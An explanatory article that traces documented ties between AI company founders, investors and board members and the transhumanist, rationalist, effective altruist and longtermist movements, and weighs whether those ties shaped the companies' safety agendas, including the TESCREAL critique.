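# Ties between AI company founders and the transhumanist and longtermist movements, and whether they shape safety agendas

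## The movements, the companies and the question

Transhumanism, the rationalist community, effective altruism and longtermism are overlapping intellectual movements. Some of their members were warning about the dangers of very capable AI before today's leading AI companies existed. Several founders and early backers of DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021) and xAI (2023) had links to one or more of the movements. All four companies set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Leaders of all four have said that such systems could threaten human survival. Critics on the left, and many officials in the Trump administration, trace that warning to the movements. Others reply that the warning rests on arguments and evidence about AI, regardless of who believes or funds them.

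Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Their premise, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom put it in *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), is that human nature need not be the constant that futurology and politics assume. The rationalist community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and on the danger of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Longtermists think that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may be yet to come. They therefore give special weight to existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

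### From the Extropians to longtermism

Transhumanism took its modern form in the late 1980s. Max More, a British immigrant to California, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* lists "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism" among More's principles and describes the early politics as libertarian, though More later moved away from that. The institute ran conferences, but its email list probably mattered more. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary, a critic of all four movements, names Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the young Bostrom as members of the list. In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, intending it to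 be open to every political view and more respectable to academics.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years he had concluded that getting such a system to share human values, which researchers now call alignment, was a serious problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to it. This account comes from the institute, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

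Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with initial funding from the technology writer James Martin. Sandberg (2024), a former researcher there, wrote a history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he calls neither unbiased nor complete. According to him, the ethics of human enhancement took up much of the first few years, and AI safety became a major focus only around 2010. The institute also helped to start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in November 2006, from which the rationalists' main forum, LessWrong, later grew. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Two ideas that he and his colleagues had developed recur in the work of that period: high intelligence does not guarantee good conduct, and AI systems will often behave dangerously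 unless their designers take steps to prevent it. The book became a bestseller and brought these concerns to general readers.

Effective altruism also draws on the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if you should ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you should also give up comforts to save lives far away. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009, asking members to pledge a share of their income to cost-effective charities. By the group's own count, 64 people joined within a year and pledged $21 million. The name "effective altruism" followed in 2011. Ord also worked at Bostrom's institute, and Sandberg describes much exchange between the institute and the movement. Effective altruists took up existential risk, while the institute's researchers learned to choose topics by asking where their effort would make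 the most difference.

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. Until then, people in these circles had mostly spoken of "x-risk reduction". He first defined longtermism as the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most. He later softened the definition to the view that they are one key priority among others, and reserved "strong longtermism" for the more demanding version.

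In the usual history, effective altruists started with poverty and added the far future later. Crary reverses this order, noting that Ord was collaborating with Bostrom by 2006 and that Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post. These dates show that longtermist ideas came before the effective altruist movement and that Ord, one of its founders, knew them well. They are much weaker evidence that the poverty work grew out of those ideas, since Singer's argument was enough to motivate it.

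### The astronomical waste argument

Bostrom's short 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" is the central text in this history. He addressed it to utilitarians who want to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live.

The argument begins with the resources that go to waste while space remains uncolonised. A civilisation that spread through space could use the energy and matter of other stars to support an immense number of lives. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023) quotes Bostrom's estimate that colonising the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would add more than 10<sup>29</sup> human lives. At that rate, a year's delay would lose about 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> lives. A utilitarian who considered only this loss would want technology to advance as fast as possible.

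Bostrom then brings in the chance that humanity never gets there at all. Some round numbers, chosen only for illustration, show why this changes the answer. Suppose that the resources last *T* = 1 billion years, that they support lives at a steady rate, and that humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to use them. Waiting *d* years loses *d* years' worth of lives, but if people use the time to raise the chance of survival by Δ, the wait pays whenever

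(*p* + Δ)(*T* − *d*) > *pT*.

When *p* is close to 1, this means Δ must exceed roughly *d*/*T*. A ten-year delay is justified if it cuts the risk by more than one part in 100 million, and a cut of one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about ten million years. Because survival matters so much more than speed in this calculation, Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

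This reasoning can lead people both to want AGI and to fear it. The future that makes extinction such a great loss depends on very advanced technology, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction. On these terms, reaching that future late does little harm, but never reaching it would be a disaster, and so would launching an AGI that kills everyone. Gleiberman sees the combination of attitudes as a tactic, arguing that transhumanists protected their project from attack by admitting the dangers in advance, while still promoting it. Some of them may well have thought that way, but a sincere believer in the argument would also hold both attitudes, so we cannot distinguish the two from the combination alone. The argument is also not a reason to build AGI soon, or at one's own company. A founder needs a further premise for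 that, for instance that a less careful rival will otherwise get there first.

Bostrom's later calculation, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it arrives safely and keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would still be 33%. When the model includes safety research that lowers the risk over time, it is often best to wait, though usually for less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

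In Bostrom's two papers, concern for future generations leads to patience, while concern for living people leads to something close to haste. This fits poorly with a simple picture of longtermism as the ideology of speed. The 2026 paper's result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure and leaves out everyone not yet born. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent". A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom, apparently, replied that he would not endorse this moral stance all things considered but thought it worth working out as one part of a larger view.

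### Where the movements disagree

Many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI. The movement has three main causes, according to an AFP explainer that The Standard carried in autumn 2026: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, the last being the most controversial. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on interviews and documents, and describes disagreement within the movement over how to rank these causes. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large EA grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, said in an interview for the paper that the leadership had moved towards existential risk and might seem out of touch with everyone else. A donor to malaria charities called the huge expected values in longtermist calculations "magic numbers". These interviews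 show that there is a split, but not how many people are on each side.

The leadership did not always favour work on AI either. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, even though he agreed with many of its views. He saw few well-placed experts endorsing its mission. Open Philanthropy, which he later ran, reversed that judgement in 2015, and Karnofsky cited *Superintelligence* as one of the reasons.

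Those who do put AI first disagree widely about what to do. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Bostrom wrote his 2026 paper partly as an answer to them, pointing out that everyone will also die, only later, if nobody builds it. Transhumanists have never agreed on whether AI will bring a sudden break in history. Someone shaped by these circles might give to malaria charities, start an AI company or campaign to close one, so we can predict very little from a founder's link to "the movements" until we know which people and ideas it involves.

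### Safety agendas, and three claims to keep apart

Remarks about extinction are easy to collect but hard to compare between companies. A company's safety agenda is a more reliable basis for comparison. It consists of the dangers the company chooses to study, test for, set limits on and raise with governments, and the dangers it leaves out. Papers and staffing indicate what a company studies, and the evaluations it publishes with each new model indicate what it tests for. Its limits appear in its frontier safety framework, the published policy in which it names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Testimony and lobbying disclosures cover its dealings with governments.

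Identifying what safety agendas omit requires an independent list of harms. Crary's includes loss of privacy, biased algorithms, fake news, exploited workers and energy use. She calls these "AI ethics" issues and uses "AI safety" only for the fear of a rogue AGI. That division may describe two camps of campaigners, but a company can test the same model for bias and for whether it helps with weapons. Using the division as a definition would also assume that safety work ignores present harms, which needs to be checked for each company.

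People who argue about the movements' influence often treat three separate claims as one: that the companies' founders or backers have ties to the movements, that those ties caused the companies' attention to existential risk, and that this attention is unwarranted.

Critics and insiders largely agree that the ties exist. Crary and Gleiberman, who oppose the movements, describe many of the same people and institutions as Sandberg and MIRI, who write from inside them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about labels. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of effective altruism, while AFP's reporters describe his personal and professional circle as entwined with it.

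Causation is disputed. Gleiberman makes a strong form of the case for it, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism with an agenda that has hardly changed since the late 1990s. (Others extend the thesis to seven ideologies, grouped under the acronym TESCREAL.) Her evidence includes a 2002 strategy document in which the sociologist James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists that they would win more support by stressing safety and fairness. The document is good evidence of what one organiser wanted, but much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky. MIRI dates his turn to alignment to between 2000 and 2003 and attributes it to his having noticed a real problem. Those dates are consistent with either explanation. Causation is even harder to establish inside a company, because the tie may have produced the belief (influence), or people who already held the belief may have joined the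 movement or attracted its money (selection).

Whether the attention is warranted is a separate question, and Crary does not rely on history alone to answer it. She objects that longtermists' total utilitarianism ranks a vast population with barely tolerable lives above a smaller one that lives well, and she doubts that language models will become agents able to question their own impulses. Even if the moral objection succeeds, much of the worry remains, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive. Critics who appeal to origins instead are making a debunking argument, which infers that a belief is unreliable because its causes have no connection with whether it is true. To succeed, they would have to show that the founders would have come to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous. Defenders have a similar problem, because a sound argument that AI is dangerous does not show that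 any particular founder was moved by it rather than by money or friendship.

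## What ties are documented, company by company

Founders' documented ties to these movements range from book recommendations to marriages and fall into five kinds: a stated belief, a membership or pledge, money the company received, a family or household link, and a seat in the company's governance.

These ties are evidence for different things. A stated belief shows what a founder thought on a given date, or wanted others to think, but not where the idea came from. An investment shows that the investor liked the company, but the founders may have taken the money without sharing the investor's views. Relatives could disagree about AI as easily as they often do about politics and religion. Only a seat on a governing board brings formal power, and the other directors can still outvote one member. The date matters for every kind of tie, because a tie that came after a founder's belief cannot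 have produced it.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had the earliest ties. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), closes by asking whether building such machines is a good idea, and the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his research. In August 2010 he and Hassabis both spoke at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in San Francisco. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He was therefore worried before DeepMind had any investors to please. But he already knew people in these circles, having worked around 2000 for Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and transhumanist, so the dates don't show whether his worry drew him to these circles or came from them.

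Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped start the Summit in 2006 and gave the institute much of its early money. Hassabis has told interviewers that he went to the 2010 meeting hoping to win Thiel over, and Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's first investors. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another donor to the institute, also invested. Tallinn has described his stakes in AI companies as a way to get safety concerns heard. All these investors' stakes in DeepMind ended when Google bought the company in 2014.

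The later ties are weaker. VentureBeat's July 2023 rundown of four companies' links to effective altruism reported that Hassabis had spoken at EA conferences and that two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar, identified as effective altruists. It also listed an interview that a third researcher, Pushmeet Kohli, gave to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement. Calling oneself an effective altruist is about the best evidence of membership. Talks and interviews are much weaker evidence, since people often accept invitations from groups they do not belong to.

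### OpenAI

Two of OpenAI's founders recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before the company existed. Musk did so on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. In the second part of the post, a few weeks later, he thanked Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, among others, for reading his drafts. People close to the movements were therefore commenting on Altman's views about AI risk about nine months before OpenAI's launch, although it is unclear from the acknowledgement whether they changed those views.

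Altman's private emails from 2015 broadly match what he was saying in public. In May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The astronomical waste argument needs this additional premise to justify starting an AI company. In June he proposed five people to govern the new lab: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and himself. That board never formed, but the email shows that Altman wanted Moskovitz, EA's biggest donor, in OpenAI's governance from the start.

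These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, of betraying a shared plan for a nonprofit. Documents from 2017 suggest more mixed motives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, warned Musk that the control he wanted could lead to the AI dictatorship they had set out to prevent. Brockman asked himself in his diary what would take his wealth to $1 billion.

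The case went to trial in Oakland in 2026, and over three weeks the jury saw emails, text messages and diary entries. The verdict did not settle the question of motives, because the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They took less than two hours to decide, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* in the Los Angeles Times, and the judge had made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. The documents are still better evidence than the testimony, because the founders wrote them before they had a lawsuit to win. But each side's lawyers chose documents that damaged the other side, so the selection is a poor guide to how often the founders thought about money or about extinction.

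Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. On its web page about the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Two later directors also had EA backgrounds. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of the EA charity Effective Ventures. Both left the board in November 2023.

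Effective altruists were more common among OpenAI's staff than among its founders. According to Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), many in OpenAI's safety group were early adherents. VentureBeat says that Jan Leike, then head of alignment, reportedly identified with the movement, and that Altman had completed the 80,000 Hours course but had also criticised effective altruism. Taking a course is weak evidence of membership. The solid evidence of Altman's ties is a belief he stated, his choice of advisers and the grant OpenAI accepted.

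### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Writers who call him a longtermist usually cite a remark from August 2022, when he described MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* as "a close match for my philosophy". But there is no record that he joined the movement or signed its giving pledge. The remark also came too late to explain his worries about AI. In a television interview in June 2014, before he recommended Bostrom's book, Musk said that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology.

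In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn had co-founded. The donation is often listed among Musk's ties to the movement. Since the money went from him to the movement, it suggests that he already cared about AI safety.

xAI's other tie is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and became an adviser to the company in July 2023. VentureBeat reported that the centre received more than 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, and that Hendrycks had become interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours. He says that he was never an effective altruist and that AI safety can stand apart from the movement. He took a salary of one dollar from xAI and no shares. An unpaid adviser without a vote has access to the founder but no means of overruling him, so this barely counts as a governance tie.

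### Anthropic

Anthropic has ties of all five kinds, and more ties than the other three companies. Its seven founders all came from OpenAI. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

Much of Anthropic's early money came from people in the movements. Anthropic (2021) named Tallinn as the lead investor in its first big funding round, of $124 million. The other investors included Moskovitz, the longtermist grantmaker Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of EA's largest donors, led the second round, of $580 million, which Anthropic announced in April 2022. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again,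 alongside Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in Anthropic in late 2021 for 13.5% of the company, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). His investment made up about 86% of the round. Mutual acquaintances had introduced him to Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, and both men were concerned about powerful AI. This looks like selection, in that Bankman-Fried found a founder who already shared his concern.

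After FTX collapsed in November 2022, its bankruptcy administrators sold its stake in Anthropic to repay customers. In the main sale, in March 2024, a fund linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala agreed to pay nearly $500 million, the trading firm Jane Street nearly $100 million and funds managed by Fidelity over $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The sales raised $1.34 billion in total. (Grigera Naón gives that total as Jane Street's spending alone, which does not match the court filing.) The stake of EA's most notorious donor therefore went to buyers with no particular interest in the movement. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer personally own their stake either. A spokesperson said they moved it to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, according to an Associated Press story that WFTV carried in November 2026.

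The two early rounds came to $704 million, which was nearly half of the $1.45 billion Anthropic had raised by July 2023 but only about 0.5% of the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026. They may still have mattered a great deal, because Anthropic had about 40 employees in early 2022, and a company that small can depend on its first investors for its survival.

#### The board and the trust

In July 2023 Anthropic's board had four members: the two Amodeis, the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi, and Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, who had by then moved to Open Philanthropy. Vox reported that he represented the first-round investors.

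Anthropic was also setting up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that cannot pay dividends but lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The first trustees Anthropic named were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Vox noted that the list seemed to "draw disproportionately from one particular social movement". Robinson ran one of EA's central charities, Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, and Matheny had once worked at Bostrom's institute.

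Four of the five have left the trust. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Bahl and Robinson left in early 2026, as Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining. Cuéllar has since left the trust for a job at Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the trustees as of October 2026 as Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant. Of these four trustees, only Shah has a documented EA background.

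Anthropic's board changed in a similar way. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors whom the trust had chosen by October: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust had yet to fill a fourth seat. The LessWrong user loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell, and complained that the trust's founding agreement was still secret, which makes the trust's real powers hard to judge.

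According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market flotation, the trust will elect most of the board, while the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals (Reuters, *Who controls powerful AI?*, in The Standard). Mowshowitz, a blogger from the rationalist community, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which is a complaint, since he wants more attention to extinction. His description also counts against the idea that effective altruists now run Anthropic through the trust. If the movements influence the company today, they do so mainly through its founders and staff.

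#### Family, staff and pledges

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy, and Fortune (2025) reported the hiring the following month. A year later he led the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. His marriage is the family tie at these companies most directly connected to a safety agenda. Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, was formerly married to MacAskill.

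Dario Amodei, Clark and Askell have publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge, promising to give at least 10% of their income to charity. Transformer also cites a 2019 blog post by Ben Mann titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", and calls Mann a co-founder, although he is not among the seven in Sataua's list. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so it has little reason to exaggerate an embarrassing link.

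Most Anthropic employees have no documented tie to effective altruism. More than 60 current and former employees have signed the 10% pledge, according to a Financial Times count reported in Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by November 2026, so the known signatories are equal to roughly 1% of that number. The true share of supporters is probably higher, since people can sign without announcing where they work and can agree with the movement without signing anything.

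All seven Anthropic founders have also made a separate pledge, their largest, to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he argued that people who grow rich from AI have a duty to address its economic effects and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. The pledge was worth about $112 billion when Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and about $118 billion at the closing price five days later.

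The founders do not have to give any of that money away. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. They also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. They would lose little control by giving, because a founder who keeps 2% of the shares held at the flotation still has a say in how the founders' joint vote is cast. The pledge does not mention effective altruism (EA), and Amodei's reason for it was inequality among people alive now. It should count as an EA tie only if the money goes to EA causes, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

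One anecdote suggests that the founders' interest in this sort of giving is old. Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing how to investigate which charitable causes could do the most good. He finished his doctorate in 2009, two years before effective altruism had its name, so if his memory is right, the two men were interested in the movement's central question before there was much of a movement to recruit them. However, he told the story in 2025, long after the friendship had become part of the company's history.

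### The founders' denials

Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he is not a member of the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Askell said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

Critics have several reasons to doubt Anthropic's distance from effective altruism. The most obvious are that Dario Amodei signed the movement's best-known pledge and that his sister Daniela married one of its leaders. She also told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, which some effective altruists found hard to reconcile with her husband's career. The label became an embarrassment after Bankman-Fried's arrest, and Hao describes in *Gods and Demons* how many people in technology quickly dropped it while keeping the same friends, values and vocabulary. By 2026 Anthropic had further reasons to keep its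 distance, since it had investors to reassure and faced a hostile White House.

For these reasons, the founders' denials are weak evidence about what they believe. The denials may still be true, because a person can give to effective charities and fear AI without wanting to belong to a movement. The ties are documented however the founders describe themselves.

The critics have political and financial motives as well. In September 2026 a political adviser to President Trump wrote a memo that circulated in the White House. It listed both Amodeis among the people who built the EA network and called their family ties "The Anthropic knot". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, obtained the memo and reported that the adviser had drafted it with Trump in mind, as the president's allies attacked Amodei's safety warnings during the midterm campaign. They also quote an anonymous critic, a Democratic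 donor with money in an AI company. The marriage is real regardless of the critics' motives, but the claim that Dario Amodei was a founding father of effective altruism remains an allegation. He signed Ord and MacAskill's pledge, which is far from founding their movement.

### Transhumanist ties

Transhumanist interests often appear on the same lists as longtermist ones. VentureBeat, for instance, mentions public concern about the companies' links to "longtermism and transhumanism", but the ties it then describes are to effective altruism. A person can easily have one interest without the other. Someone who pays to have his body frozen may care mainly about his own future, and a longtermist may think that extending the lives of people now alive matters very little compared with the fate of later generations.

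Altman has the longest transhumanist record of the founders. In his 2017 blog post "The Merge", he argued that people and machines were already merging and that this was probably the best outcome available. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that he had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains so that someone could one day upload their contents. The same magazine reported in 2023 that he had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain-computer interfaces.

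Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. He has often presented it as a response to AI risk, arguing that people with a fast connection to computers would be better able to keep up with superintelligent machines. Brain implants are a transhumanist technology, and reducing AI risk is an aim that longtermists share. But Musk has argued against life extension, saying that society would stagnate if people lived much longer because they rarely change their minds.

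Thiel has funded research on ageing and has signed up for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of reviving it. But one tie to these movements does not imply another. Thiel helped finance Yudkowsky's institute in its early years, yet in lectures in 2025 he named Yudkowsky as the sort of person who might be the Antichrist, because Yudkowsky wanted to halt a technology.

The evidence for Anthropic is mostly in published writing. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years and might double the human lifespan. More's Extropians had similar hopes. But the essay is a statement of belief about what AI could do, and there is no public record of Amodei joining a transhumanist group or arranging to have himself frozen. He has strong ties to effective altruism and rather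 weak ones to transhumanism, the opposite of Altman.

### Founders with no known ties

Some founders have no comparable tie in the public record. This doesn't rule one out, since people rarely say publicly that they don't belong to a movement.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has no documented ties, though some people involved in the company's early years did. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and made the fortune there that later funded Open Philanthropy. Thiel was its first outside investor and sat on its board until 2022. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for most of the period, publicly dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction.

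Microsoft's ties are less clear. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has no known tie. In 2015, co-founder Bill Gates said he was concerned about superintelligence and recommended Bostrom's book. Suleyman, who has run Microsoft's consumer AI work since 2024, co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Hassabis and shared their early investors, but he has no known membership or pledge.

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded the French company Mistral after working at DeepMind and Meta. Mensch told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI amounted to talk of creating God, and that he did not believe in God. In China, Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund. He has said that his goal is AGI. He has no documented link to any of the movements, but he gives very few interviews, so the record on him is thinner than for the others.

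The table sets out the main ties by kind. "None known" covers only what is public.

| Company | Stated belief | Membership or pledge | Money received | Family or household | Seat in governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Legg on AI risk, 2008 and 2011 | Two researchers, 2023 (VentureBeat) | Thiel and Tallinn, until 2014 | None known | None known since 2014 |
| OpenAI | Musk and Altman on Bostrom's book, 2014–15 | Many safety staff (*Gods and Demons*); Leike, reported only | Open Philanthropy, 2017 (VentureBeat) | Amodei and Christiano shared Karnofsky's house, 2017 | Karnofsky from 2017; Toner and McCauley until 2023 |
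| xAI | Musk on MacAskill's book, 2022 (VentureBeat) | None known; Hendrycks denies membership | None known | None known | Hendrycks, adviser without a vote, 2023 |
| Anthropic | Mann's blog post, 2019 (Transformer) | Amodei, Clark and Askell (Transformer); alleged only: that Amodei built the movement (Curi and Caputo) | Tallinn and Moskovitz, 2021 (Anthropic); FTX, 2021–24 (Grigera Naón) | Karnofsky, on staff since 2025 (Fortune) | Muehlhauser, 2023 (Vox); Shah, 2023 to now (Kahn) |
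| Meta | None known for Zuckerberg | None known | Thiel, from 2004 | None known | Thiel, until 2022 |
| Microsoft | Gates on Bostrom's book, 2015 | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Mistral | Mensch, dismissive, 2024 | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

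## The claim that one ideology produced both the ambition and the fear

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres argue that a single belief system gave people both the ambition to build AGI and the fear of it. If they are right, Legg was acting on the same beliefs when he ranked AI as the century's greatest danger and when he helped start a company to build it.

Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020 and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist. Gebru and Torres published their case in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Cosmists hope, much as More's Extropians did, that humanity's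 descendants will settle space and take new forms.

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres begin with eugenics, Francis Galton's name for the project of improving human populations by controlling who has children. Early twentieth-century reformers put the idea into law, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. Late in the century, genetic technology raised the prospect of parents choosing their children's traits. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres treat this as a second wave of eugenics and count transhumanism as part of it. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two periods, since he popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

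Torres wrote in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that transhumanism is the "backbone" of the bundle and that Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variations on it. Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are connected to the others through shared members such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

According to Gebru and Torres, these people also think of intelligence as a quantity, and of more of it as better. Legg's doctoral thesis has a pure example, a formula that scores any agent by its average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. In this shared picture of the future, which includes both paradise and catastrophe, a machine with a high enough score could end disease and poverty and carry civilisation into space, or it could destroy everything. The religion scholar Robert Geraci had noticed this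 pattern by 2008. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council uses his work to compare AI stories with Jewish and Christian ones in which upheaval has to come before a new Eden.

In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry, but AGI has no such specification. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes several definitions that do not agree. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by whether systems outperform people at most economically valuable work. In Gebru and Torres's view, developers inherited the goal of "safe AGI" from a belief system, not from engineering, and should instead build well-defined systems for particular uses.

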